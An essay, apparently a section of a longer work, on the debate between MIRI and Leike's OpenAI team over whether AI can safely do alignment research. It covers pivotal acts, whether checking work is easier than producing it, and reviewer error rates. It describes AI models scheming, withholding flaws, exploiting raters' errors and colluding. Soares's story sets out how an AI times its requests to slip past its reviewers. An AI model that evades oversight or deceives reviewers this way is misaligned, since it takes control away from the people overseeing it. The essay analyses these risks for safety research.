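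Soares has an imaginary opponent raise an obvious weakness in the evolutionary comparison. Natural selection involved no attempt to align people with its "goal", and no means of looking inside a brain or of noticing and correcting a bad motive, while developers can at least try to do these things. In a related argument, Ngo said he expected a model trained on a lot of data rewarding obedience to value obedience about as strongly as people value survival. Yudkowsky asked if he meant as strongly as people value spreading their genes. Ngo replied that people's ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so it was no surprise that they had not come to aim at it. By contrast, a language model is trained on a lot of text about obedience before anyone rewards it for obeying.

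Soares answered the general objection by asking for a specific method, which is a fair demand to make of anyone who intends to build a superintelligence. He did not think that training a model with the problem in mind and hoping for the best counted as dealing with it. But he also said he was giving his view rather than a full argument for it, and the case for a sharp left turn relies heavily on the single example of human evolution. That example shows that abilities can outgrow the aims that produced them, but not that this will happen before AI can do useful alignment research.

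### The pivotal act that MIRI preferred

MIRI did expect people to need a powerful AI to carry out a pivotal act, an action that ends the period in which anyone could build a catastrophic system. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, only a few groups would have AGI for three months to two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would run it at a lethal level. *AGI Ruin* gives a similar figure, with five more groups able to destroy the world two years after the first. A safe, weak AI is no protection, because another company can still build a dangerous one. Whoever is ahead must therefore use the lead to carry out a pivotal act.

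Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to melt every GPU, the chips companies use to train AI. He uses it to show how drastic the act would have to be, without recommending it, and says the one he has in mind is easier to align but just as far outside respectable politics. *AGI Ruin* claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts", actions that would stop every other developer and that an AI could take while it was too weak to be a threat.

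Among the acts that would work, MIRI wanted the one that required the least dangerous thinking from the AI. Alignment research is a very poor choice by this standard. An AI that designs nanomachines could kill everyone if its goals were wrong, but it can spend its time thinking about molecules. Yudkowsky expected the first workable alignment solution to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about subjects it didn't need. An AI that solved alignment would need to think about the most dangerous subjects. It would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. It would also have to consider how an AI might deceive its overseers and what they would fail to notice, because alignment researchers study these things.

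Ngo proposed faster progress on alignment as the pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could safely use an AI for that could first do some other pivotal act that required a lower standard of alignment. He later said the only way he could think of for an AI barely smarter than a person to change the outcome was to build an aligned AI. He called this a "full-blown chicken-and-egg" problem, because the AI that did it would already have to be fully aligned.

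The subjects of alignment research may well be dangerous, but what an AI can do with them depends on how capable it is. Human alignment researchers think about deception and blind spots all day, and none of them could take over the world. A helper at their level would know about more worrying things than an AI that could design nanomachines to melt every GPU on Earth, but it would have far less power to act on them. So even if alignment research is the most dangerous subject for an AI of a given ability, it may still be a safer job for an AI than designing nanomachines, because it may need much less ability. This comparison is less reassuring for Leike's plan, which needed a great many copies, because a million fast copies of a good researcher are much more dangerous than one.

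Ngo also thought that the idea of a pivotal act assumed doom from the start. He expected the first such systems to produce great wealth and scientific advances, after which people would take AGI much more seriously. He suggested two gentler acts. AI could help monitor AI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work together without fearing a secret race, or it could produce evidence of the danger strong enough to make leaders slow down.

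Yudkowsky doubted that governments would agree to monitoring strict enough to work. He thought that arguments compelling enough to stop them would amount to superhuman manipulation, which was about the worst field in which to try to align an AI. That conclusion is hasty, since an experiment showing that an AI deceived its makers can persuade people without manipulating them. MIRI's own campaign for an international halt also relies on ordinary persuasion.

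Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop RLHF, published a reply to *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. He thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided, because no single action had to end the danger. Aligned AI systems could reduce it gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk and taking opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow. On this view, an AI doing alignment research only has to leave people better placed to deal with the next system, which takes much less capability than stopping every rival.

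### Could AI be useful before it is dangerous?

Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how useful AI would become before it was catastrophically dangerous. He expected AI systems to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before they could double the pace of AI research. By then, he thought, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He granted that this did not eliminate the problem. Leike gave much the same answer to MIRI that December.

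The history of AI offers some support for this. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a paper Ngo wrote after the first conversations with Yudkowsky, begins with "grand challenges" such as chess. AI systems met a number of them with far less general ability than people had thought necessary. If alignment research turns out the same way, U is lower than it looks. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. Nobody has a comparable way to score progress on alignment, so the shortcuts that worked for chess may not be available.

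Carlsmith, by contrast, expects any AI that could cause people to lose control to also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. One reason is that such an AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, to make later and more powerful systems share its goals. So somebody would probably have an AI capable of the research for at least some time before any disaster.

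If he is right, and if research at that level is decisive, U is no higher than D. The two could still be equal, in which case there would be no safe period. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a safe period. He is mainly concerned with the case in which AI systems can do the research but people fail to get it from them safely.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI with top human expertise could not solve alignment, and that an honest one would say so if asked to try. They argue that people would need an AI that surpassed humanity's geniuses, but could not trust such an AI before they had solved alignment. This argument puts U well above the level of the best human researchers, where even many of MIRI's critics would expect a misaligned system to be very dangerous.

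This depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If it needs an idea that no human expert could have, then many expert-level systems won't necessarily find it, however long they run. If it mostly needs a great many competent projects, AI agents that people could trust with a year's work at a time might be enough. The slow progress of human researchers is some evidence for the first possibility, but not strong evidence, because the field is small and young.

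Even if U is below D, developers would need to recognise that a model was useful and not yet dangerous, and then hold off building a much better one while it did the research. Competition pushes companies to build the better one sooner. Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that there would probably be less than five years between AGI of roughly human ability and AGI that could destroy the world. AI systems work quickly, so they might do a lot of research in a year or even a few months, but only if the company spent its computing power on alignment rather than mainly on the next model.

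### Could it be aligned well enough to help?

The other response to MIRI's argument accepts that the helper could be dangerous, and depends on developers giving it good enough goals. Carlsmith puts much of his hope in this response. He suggests that scheming might not arise in the AI systems people want to use for research, or that developers might detect or prevent it.

Yudkowsky's chicken-and-egg objection assumes that the helper must be fully aligned. People who hope to use such a system usually require only that it not covertly work against them and that it make an honest effort even when they cannot easily check the result. They also expect this to be easier to achieve in a system about as capable as human experts than in a superintelligence, because people can still follow much of its reasoning and learn from its failures. If they are right, the plan isn't circular, because people must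 first solve a smaller problem.

MIRI's side usually answers that nobody knows how to give any AI, weak or strong, a chosen goal. A weak system may behave well only because it has nothing to gain yet from behaving badly. Partial success would not help much either. An AI that was 80 per cent aligned would not be 80 per cent safe, because if its goals differed at all from its developers', it could get more of what it wants by taking control.

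That reasoning works for an AI with ambitions for the whole future, but less well for one whose aims are mostly confined to doing its job properly. Such an AI might have a slightly wrong idea of a good experiment and still have no reason to seize a data centre. Arguments about ideal planners can't settle which kind of AI results from training, because that is an empirical question.

Yudkowsky also asks for less than full alignment. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The disagreement is mainly about how hard it is to achieve any useful degree of alignment.

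Carlsmith also considers getting safe research out of AI systems that are scheming. Developers would limit what these systems could do and check everything they produced. They would leave the systems' goals unchanged and try to raise the threshold D, so that a system of a given capability could do less harm. Carlsmith finds this approach quite scary. A scheming AI could withhold its best ideas or build subtle faults into its research, and the developers would be safe only if they could detect this.

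## The exchange of December 2022

MIRI publicly answered OpenAI's plan in the first days of December 2022, when Bensinger posted *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* on LessWrong on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares. They disagreed with the plan, which Bensinger described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it, because a company that writes down a plan has to state its crucial assumptions in one place. Other people can then look for inconsistencies, and the company can see what to change when it learns something new.

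Bensinger challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans of their own. They could keep the sensitive parts vague, but he wanted something more concrete than a promise to be careful once they had built AGI. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, not even a secret one. Soares guessed that people inside each company had different plans, or pieces of plans, and had never agreed on one.

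Bensinger had not shown either company a draft. When he also posted the challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that contacting the companies would have taken him little time and that most other people could not have done it. Bensinger replied that he wanted people to feel free to criticise AI companies without asking first. He offered to publicise any answer from them, especially one that proved MIRI wrong.

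In March 2023, DeepMind's alignment team released slides from a talk about its strategy, and Anthropic published its views on AI safety. The slides were only an outline of the team's own views, so they fell short of the company-wide plan Bensinger had asked for.

He also asked readers to write up their objections to OpenAI's plan. Yudkowsky and Soares were considering writing up their own, but they wanted readers to go first, without hints from MIRI. If readers found the important flaws themselves, MIRI's critique would be unnecessary, and the field would depend less on a few people to notice fatal mistakes.

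### What readers found wrong with the plan

Bensinger had called it OpenAI's plan "as an organization". In a reply, one reader doubted that the company's leaders had endorsed it and assumed that it belonged to an alignment team with no control over the rest of the company.

The plan needed the cooperation of whoever decided when to build the next model. If the alignment team used one model to work out how to align its successor, the company would have to either wait for the result before building the successor or be confident that the successor would do no serious harm in the meantime. The reader summed up the plan as "Let's first build an AI to make us smarter, and then try again," and saw no evidence that OpenAI could make itself wait. They wanted OpenAI to list its assumptions, publish predictions that would test them, and set up a way to change course if the assumptions proved false.

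Another reader argued that developers could not find out whether a very intelligent model was aligned by watching how it behaved. They can select for intelligence, because a model can't fake the ability to solve a hard problem, but it can fake good intentions. If it knows that developers are testing it, a misaligned model will behave as an aligned one would. For a sufficiently intelligent model,

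P(good behaviour | aligned) ≈ P(good behaviour | misaligned),

so good behaviour should not change anyone's estimate of whether it is aligned.

The reasoning is sound if the two probabilities are equal. That requires a misaligned model that understands its situation, sees a reason to hide its goals and almost never reveals them. Leike was betting that a model could be useful in research well before it could do all this. A third commenter attributed much the same belief to OpenAI, that for the next few years models would have the research ability of a graduate student and almost no capacity for deception.

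*OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.*, a response from January 2023, judged the plan against a management checklist under which goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. It first objected that OpenAI wanted AI that was "value aligned" and would "follow human intent", terms that nobody had defined in enough detail. This is true, but the same objection applies to nearly every alignment plan, including any that MIRI might have proposed.

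### Leike's five reasons for optimism

Leike thanked the commenters and asked for more criticism. On 5 December he published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, and told the LessWrong readers that he did not expect it to persuade most of them. He gave five reasons:

1. AI had developed in a favourable direction. A few years earlier, the likeliest route to AGI had seemed to be training agents from scratch in games, where they would learn to win but learn little about people. Language models already know a lot about human values, and developers had found it surprisingly easy to improve their behaviour.
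2. The goal was modest. People only had to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than they could.
3. Judging alignment research is easier than producing it.
4. Researchers could improve their methods step by step, once they had a basic system that worked and a way of measuring whether each change helped.
5. Language models would become capable enough. Leike expected them eventually to beat his team at any task that takes in a limited amount of text and produces text, and much of alignment research fits that description.

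The modest goal was the alignment MVP he had proposed in March, with some new precautions. The helper would not need a lasting memory, because engineers could train it on whatever it had to know. They could also deliberately damage its knowledge of subjects it did not need. If safety measures made it slow or expensive, that would matter less than for a commercial product, since it would not have to compete with less careful rivals. But people would have to examine its work more closely than an ordinary product, because the research would influence how they built the next generation of AI and so gave the helper a way to try to gain power.

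The encouraging evidence Leike cited included a test of whether models can recognise more flaws in their own answers than they point out. The test compares how well a model detects flaws when trained to do so with how well it describes them when asked for criticism. A large gap would suggest that the model leaves out flaws it can detect. Leike's team found a surprisingly small gap and struggled to produce a clear example of a larger one, but he was still worried that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

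He warned readers not to get carried away by results from systems less intelligent than people. He wrote that developers should have to show that each new system is sufficiently aligned, rather than assume it is because the last one was. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he still describes alignment as "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

### The theorem prover

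Leike then answered MIRI's objection that only AI systems too dangerous to run can do alignment research. As he described MIRI's reasoning, a researcher without strong consequentialist reasoning would miss important aspects of how a smart AI would behave and seek power. Leike thought it hopeless for anyone to model the thoughts of a system much smarter than themselves, but he thought researchers could study its incentives, meaning what its training rewards, and predict from these what it would try to do. He admitted that this would not work for a model that had learned a goal other than the one rewarded, and that researchers would have to deal with that problem separately.

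Leike's other answer was that much weaker systems could help, such as a hypothetical program that proves theorems. A researcher gives it a precise mathematical statement, and it returns a proof or a counterexample. A separate program checks every step of the proof. The researcher doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it found the proof, because the checker will reject a bad one. Leike thought such a system would speed up any alignment research based on formal mathematics. It could also help people verify computer programs and find security holes in them.

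Yudkowsky had accepted in 2021 that mathematics might be an exception to his argument, so he had little reason to dispute the example. But the example doesn't show how much of alignment can be stated as theorems. A programmer can define exactly what it means for a program never to write outside its own memory and then ask for a proof, but nobody has a comparable definition of a model that is not trying to deceive its developers. Much of the difficulty is in writing the statement to be proved, which somebody has to do before a theorem prover can be used.

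AI systems can now do what Leike described, on far harder problems than most people expected. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checkers. Two months earlier, OpenAI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

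Leike's example suggests a specialised engine, but *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes Claude as a large language model, and Anthropic's customers use it for programming, writing and much else. The checker works just as well on a proof from a general model, but it checks only the proof, not whether the model broke into another computer while working on it. Williams recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same theorem to illustrate this danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Nothing of the kind happened in 2026, which is some evidence that a model can do extremely hard mathematics without doing whatever it takes to get the answer.

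Yudkowsky was still alarmed. He called the theorem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but also that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. The second possibility fits Yudkowsky's 2021 concession about mathematics.

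The Riemann proof also shows how much people must do before and after a computer checks a proof. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community confirmed that the code both states the right theorem and proves it. They could check the statement because mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, whereas alignment researchers have no agreed statement to compare a theorem with. No one yet has a complete explanation of the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and Alpöge found it harder to simplify than he had expected. A proof that nobody understands can still establish that a system has some property, but it gives researchers few ideas to use on the next system.

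It is harder to find evidence that alignment research has gained from AI's success in mathematics. The most famous proofs of 2026 are in pure mathematics and don't help a developer work out whether a model is honest. Leike was right that AI could assist his kind of research before it caused a catastrophe. His team gets a great deal of help from AI with writing research code and reading transcripts, but a proof checker can't verify most of that work.

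### Assisting research and doing it

Leike had argued that a weaker system could help with alignment research, but he did not specify how much. On LessWrong, under a link to his post *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, one commenter suggested that doing good alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning but assisting it does not. The commenter gave the example of Google Docs, which assisted their own alignment research without doing any reasoning.

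The commenter was happy for OpenAI to build tools that made researchers perhaps 20 per cent more productive, but would not call that an approach to alignment. The commenter argued that Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, might have sped up the field by about as much, but nobody called its list of planned website features a plan to solve alignment.

Leike's argument appeared to depend on both kinds of system, because his case for safety was about assistants, but some of the benefits he expected could come only from AI that did the research itself. If every assistant needs a skilled person to direct it, the shortage of researchers remains, and a company can't get much more alignment research just by buying more chips. The commenter proposed that AI counts as doing the research itself when doubling the number of chips almost doubles progress. They expected systems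 that passed this test to arrive so close to the end that nobody should rely on them.

They also doubted that OpenAI would notice when an assistant turned into something more dangerous. If a model starts to reason about consequences, its developers will probably just see it getting better at its job, which is what they are trying to achieve.

Leike agreed that the question could be one of degree, and asked how much consequentialist reasoning an AI would need in order to do 95 or 99 per cent of the work. Automating that much would speed up research enormously, but only if the percentage refers to working time rather than the number of tasks. If the last 5 per cent of tasks include finding the original ideas that MIRI considers essential, they might take people longer than all the other tasks combined.

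Leike also suspected the two sides might mean different things by consequentialist reasoning. He imagined a theorem prover trained like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The prover would learn some planning from searches through possible steps. But each theorem would be a separate episode, meaning a stretch of training that ends with a score, and nothing that happened afterwards could affect that score. In that sense, the prover's goals would not extend beyond the current theorem. Leike thought where developers ended each episode would matter a lot in practice, at least in the medium term, though he said tricky questions remained.

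Short episodes are a sensible safeguard, because training never rewards the prover for giving up one theorem to gain an advantage later. The prover could still learn a longer-term goal, but short episodes make that less likely. However, research often takes a long time to show results. Someone who chooses an experiment in March may not know until May whether it was a good choice, and an AI trained only on short tasks gets little practice at such decisions. Developers who want AI to run whole projects will therefore be tempted to lengthen the episodes. They can give an AI longer tasks without training it on longer episodes, but they have a reason to do both if they want it to do those tasks well.

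### Speeding up capabilities first

The remaining objection was about which kind of research AI would accelerate first. Leike conceded that by the time AI could automate his team's work, which was mostly ordinary machine learning, an intelligence explosion might already have begun, with AI systems building better AI systems. Alignment researchers would then have to make a lot of progress very quickly to keep up.

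He gave four answers. He expected other people to automate machine learning anyway. Once they had, a company could move chips from capabilities research to alignment whenever its alignment methods were inadequate. Researchers could also concentrate on tasks that helped alignment more than capabilities. Finally, he argued that AI progress had depended more on computing power than on research, so faster research might not accelerate it much.

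The prediction in the first answer has held up well, since AI companies now use agents for a large part of their research. But it does not explain why an alignment team should join in. A commenter on LessWrong asked why OpenAI's safety researchers did not leave the job to others and work on something like interpretability instead. The commenter added that if others would not do the job well enough, the safety team would speed up capabilities by doing it.

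Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, also found the answer confusing. In *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, he quoted an earlier version from Leike's March post and summarised it as "yes it might, but that's going to happen anyway so it's fine". He agreed that if AI was already advancing capabilities, people should use it for alignment. But he asked why this made the situation fine when the tool OpenAI was counting on might do more harm than good.

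Ladish thought that a misaligned AGI would be much easier to build than an aligned one, so he expected a general research assistant to lead to a misaligned one first. He saw two ways to avoid this. OpenAI could build an assistant that was better at alignment research than at capabilities research, which he thought was unlikely to work, or it could build a general assistant and let only the alignment team use it. The second option would require excellent security, and the company would have to resist using its best research tool on its products. If this was OpenAI's plan, Ladish wanted the company to say so openly.

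Leike's idea of moving chips to alignment depends on the same kind of restraint. He argued that a team could ask for more chips much more easily than it could ask colleagues to stop work that excited them, and that every developer has an incentive to align its AI. This is reasonable, but the company can still refuse, and the Superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

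A commenter under Ladish's article offered a bleaker account of the strategy, without fully believing it. In this account, the alignment team had little say over OpenAI's speed or direction, but it could learn how to automate alignment research so that the company could do a lot of it quickly if a frightening incident changed its mind. The commenter thought this was a bad plan in general, but perhaps one of the best available to people already inside OpenAI.

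Leike suggested that AI might help alignment in particular by helping researchers settle the basic concepts of their field, which was still immature. He also thought that his team could become much more effective just by choosing better projects, even without automating any of its engineering. But choosing projects was the part of the work he would least like to entrust to a model he was not confident was aligned.

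Leike himself gave little weight to the argument about computing power. He cited past trends in which the computing power used in AI doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency improvements from research doubled what people could do with it every 16 months. Over a year, that is about 3.5 doublings from computing power and 0.75 from research. If AI made research twice as fast, the total would rise only from about 4.3 doublings a year to 5. At ten times the speed, research would add 7.5 doublings, more than twice as many as computing power. This crude calculation ignores that research itself needs chips and may run out of easy improvements. But it suggests that the argument is reassuring only while AI speeds up research modestly, and the plan was to speed it up enormously. Leike's own doubts were that the trends might not continue and that someone might discover a much better design for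 AI models.

In the replies to Bensinger's challenge, the reader who had asked whose plan it was argued that if AI helped capabilities as much as alignment and there was still enough time to solve alignment, people could presumably have solved it without AI. Another reader replied that this did not follow, because there might be enough time only with the extra speed AI provided, and companies might also put a larger share of their effort into alignment as AGI approached. The first reader conceded the point as written, but still doubted that OpenAI could keep its assistants away from capabilities research.

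In 2023 Soares extended the objection to research meant only to explain how AI systems work, predicting that it too would improve their capabilities first. He expected that people who could see in detail how a language model produces its answers would find a mess of lucky accidents and makeshift tricks. Untangling it might eventually show them how to give a model the goals they wanted. But he thought that well before then it would show them where the model was inefficient or its parts interfered with each other, and someone would use this to build a better one. He made an exception for an AI that was already correcting its own flaws, but thought such an AI would soon kill everyone.

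Soares expected AI helpers to be useful for capabilities long before they were useful for alignment. He no longer thought people could feasibly finish alignment research before dangerous AI arrived. One alternative he suggested was uploading, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer.

He presented the order of events as a guess and gave no case in which a discovery about a model's internals had improved capabilities first. If he is right, though, moving chips to alignment will not be enough, because the alignment team's own discoveries would speed up capabilities unless the company both kept them secret and refrained from using them.

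### What became of MIRI's critique

Yudkowsky and Soares considered writing a full critique of OpenAI's 2022 plan but do not appear to have published one, though they returned to the idea of using AI for alignment in their 2025 book. The closest they came at the time was Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness*, posted on LessWrong on 21 March 2023. He described it as a fragment of his answer to the question of where plans like OpenAI's fail, and added that there was much more to say about why alignment is an especially tricky task to give an AI.

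Soares was responding to researchers at large AI companies who had suggested simply training AI not to deceive people. He tells a story about an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought about deceiving them. The AI notices that very long instructions cause long delays, and estimates a more than 1 per cent chance that the next set will tie up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays happen because human operators read the instructions and decide whether to reject them. The AI can't think about how to avoid this review, because its training blocks the thought.

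The AI then restates the problem in a different form, as it does whenever it gets stuck. It represents the laboratory and its operators as an abstract network, like those it has learned to search in strategy games, and looks for a route through. The route it finds is to send a dozen small requests, wait for a particular weekday and then send the long one. This gets it past its reviewers without it having a thought that would have counted as deceptive in its training.

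Soares argues that deceiving the operators really would help this AI reach its objective, and that a good problem solver has many ways of discovering useful facts. Developers can train it to avoid obvious thoughts of deception, but they can't stop it from looking at problems from new angles without making it much less intelligent. In December Leike had suggested that developers might deal with wrong goals by watching for them and retraining the model when they appeared, as long as the developers could reliably judge what the model was doing. In Soares's story, however, the first sign of trouble is that the AI has found a way to evade the people judging it.

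Soares called the story implausible in its details. He claimed that solving the problem would take a much deeper understanding of AI than most people expected, not that it was impossible. Some of Leike's precautions would also prevent this particular scenario. In the story, the AI finds its solution by studying a long record of past delays, but Leike's assistant would have no lasting memory and would not set its own goals or pursue them over long periods. Those limits suit an assistant that answers one question at a time, but they would be much harder to keep for a system that ran research projects for months, which is closer to what OpenAI needed if AI was to do nearly all of the work.

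## Whether good alignment work is easier to recognise than to produce

An AI system that runs research projects for months helps only if people can tell its good results from its bad ones in much less time than the research would have taken them. Leike thought they could, because he believed alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. When an interviewer asked Yudkowsky in 2023 why he doubted that AI could help with alignment, he said his doubt centred on this claim.

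OpenAI's plan relied on good alignment work being easier to recognise than to produce, both to save time and to train the model. Engineers would reward the model for research that reviewers approved of, so if reviewers often approved of bad research, the model would learn to produce the kind of bad research they liked.

### Leike's case

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike collected examples from many fields to show that checking work is easier than producing it. The most exact come from computer science, where problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly belong to a class called NP. Suppose a school has to fit its exams into ten sessions. Anyone can check a finished timetable by looking for pupils with two exams at once, but finding a timetable that works may take far longer. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every NP problem quickly.

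Leike's other examples are less formal. Football fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can tell which of two phones is nicer to hold, though they could not build either. Employers assess work in a small fraction of the time their staff take to do it, and he argued that if these assessments didn't work, promotions and dismissals would be essentially random.

Leike admitted that academic research is hard to judge and that a lot of poor work gets funding. But he was encouraged by an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. The committees still agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94 per cent on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a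 presentation.

Much of the 77 per cent agreement could be expected by chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, mostly because both would reject most papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers are right, since they may share blind spots. Leike claimed only that the principle seems true for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS. He also asked whether people would have counted it against him if the committees had agreed no more often than chance. They surely would have, so the result deserves some weight.

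Leike also gave counterexamples. Shoppers can't judge nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and the market is full of bad ones. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but without the key it is very hard to tell whether an encrypted file contains one. Leike accepted that his examples did not prove the principle for alignment research, though he thought they strongly supported it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on scalable oversight, he claimed that the principle does hold for alignment research, but added that nobody really knew how well the proposed oversight methods worked.

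Leike also argued, without relying on other fields, that research done entirely by humans depends on people being able to recognise a good alignment proposal. If they couldn't, a human who found the solution would not be able to convince anyone else to use it, and every developer would have to solve the problem again for itself.

This is a good reply to anyone who distrusts AI research but expects human research to succeed. But it assumes that the two kinds of proposal are equally hard to judge. Readers had discussed this earlier in 2022 under *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, a LessWrong post about Leike's March proposal. One pointed out that people can trust an author who has been right about other problems. Another wrote that human authors make honest mistakes but seldom design a proposal to look secure when it isn't. If reviewers could not tell safe proposals from unsafe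 ones, they would still do better with the human ones, because most people who work on alignment want it to succeed.

A third reader thought people would be too easy to convince, the opposite of Leike's concern. The reader argued that informal arguments often persuade people despite hidden flaws, as the history of cryptography shows. Another commenter replied that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is clearly easier than inventing it. The reader answered that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken only about a tenth of the effort already spent on learning what makes a cipher good, and that nobody has proved AES secure. They may both be right. Judging one more cipher takes little effort once a field has learned how to judge ciphers, but alignment researchers are still learning how to judge alignment work.

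### Yudkowsky's case

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than its reviewers can consider options they would never think of. Its proposals would take effect in a world nobody fully understands, so people can't work out the consequences by reading the proposals. He gives the example of showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century, who could inspect every part and still not know why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they had never heard of. He concludes that people could not make any world-saving AI output safe by checking it first.

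He adds that human raters make systematic errors. A model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will learn to predict the errors too. If engineers then train another model to get the highest ratings, that model will score highest where the raters are wrong in its favour.

Some of this applies better to a plan for changing the world than to a research result, which people can test before they rely on it. Yudkowsky's interviewer similarly said in 2023 that in most domains it is easier to verify than to generate. Yudkowsky replied that this is because in most domains people can try something and see if it works, or check an answer against known criteria. He thought alignment lacked both advantages. A system too weak to kill anyone does not behave like one that can, so people may learn little from a successful trial on the weak system. If an AI assures them that the trial is a fair test,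 they have to trust it about what they are trying to check. He compared this to an investment adviser who wants all your money and offers a toy model as proof that the strategy works.

The interviewer also suggested asking the AI for a mathematical proof that its method works. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could state the right theorem would already have solved nearly all of the problem. If the AI supplied the theorem as well, people would have to rely on its informal explanation of what the theorem meant.

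Yudkowsky also cited the state of the field, which he said he had watched for 20 years. He and Christiano would each put forward a view, people would argue about it, and "They can't figure out who's right." If informed people can't tell which of two human proposals is good, their approval is a poor signal for training an AI. Yudkowsky expected a model trained on that approval to exploit flaws in its readers' judgment. He thought that if engineers kept making an AI smarter until even he began to approve of its ideas, it would have found out how to fool him.

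In another exchange on LessWrong, Yudkowsky described a hypothetical essay contest. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, asks what it is getting wrong about AI risk, and its judges always award the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than they thought. He asked how anyone could use those judges' ratings to train an AI with better views than the judges had. The person he asked proposed training an AI to imitate how reasonable people improve their opinions over time. Developers would look at how it responded to new evidence and, provided it was not badly misaligned, let it reason for much longer than people could.

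Another participant thought this still depended on good performance carrying over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Experiments can test whether it does, and OpenAI's later work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, addressed part of the question.

The disagreements Yudkowsky described are mostly about how future AI systems will behave, which nobody can yet observe. Researchers who disagree about that can still agree on whether an experiment had a proper control group. Yudkowsky himself made an exception for interpretability. He said people can see the results and verify that they are good, and he suggested offering billions of dollars in prizes for them.

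Leike wrote that the alignment community largely disagrees about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress, which was one reason he preferred work with measurable results. So the two men partly agreed about which parts of the field are easy to judge, but disagreed about whether AI could get far enough by working on those parts.

### A worked example

A reviewer who is usually right may still approve mostly bad work if good work is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI produces 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 10 are sound, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. The reviewer would approve 9 sound proposals and about 50 unsound ones, so only about 15 per cent of the approved proposals would be sound.

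Now suppose the AI is trying to fool the reviewer, and half of its unsound proposals pass. The reviewer still passes 9 sound proposals but also passes 495 unsound ones, so the share of passed proposals that are sound falls below 2 per cent.

| Case | Sound proposals passed | Unsound proposals passed | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| One review, AI aims to fool the reviewer | 9 | 495 | 1.8% |
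| One review that passes 0.1% of unsound proposals | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Two reviews whose errors are independent | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |

AI assistance would have to make the reviewer much less likely to pass unsound work. Helping the reviewer spot every sound proposal would raise the share of approved proposals that are sound only from 15 to 17 per cent. For that share to reach 90 per cent, the reviewer could pass only about one in every 1,000 unsound proposals, down from about 50.

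Leike made the same point in a comment under *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*. He wrote that rejecting good proposals does not matter much, because an organisation can use more computing power to generate others, but that accepting bad ones matters a great deal. He thought people without AI help would probably accept some bad proposals, though he was not certain of this for the first useful systems. He was fairly optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at judging proposals than at producing them.

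A second review raises the share of sound proposals from 15 to 77 per cent, but only if the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If both reviewers have the same weakness, a proposal that gets past one because of it will get past the other too. Two copies of the same AI model would probably share many weaknesses.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would help each other even if their goals differed. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and another checks the designs, and each secretly wants something people do not. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approved its design. He says human-level systems could not make this version of the deal, because the checker has to be able to verify the commitment. Leike wanted assistants around human level, so a more immediate worry than such deals is that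 the assistants might miss the same errors.

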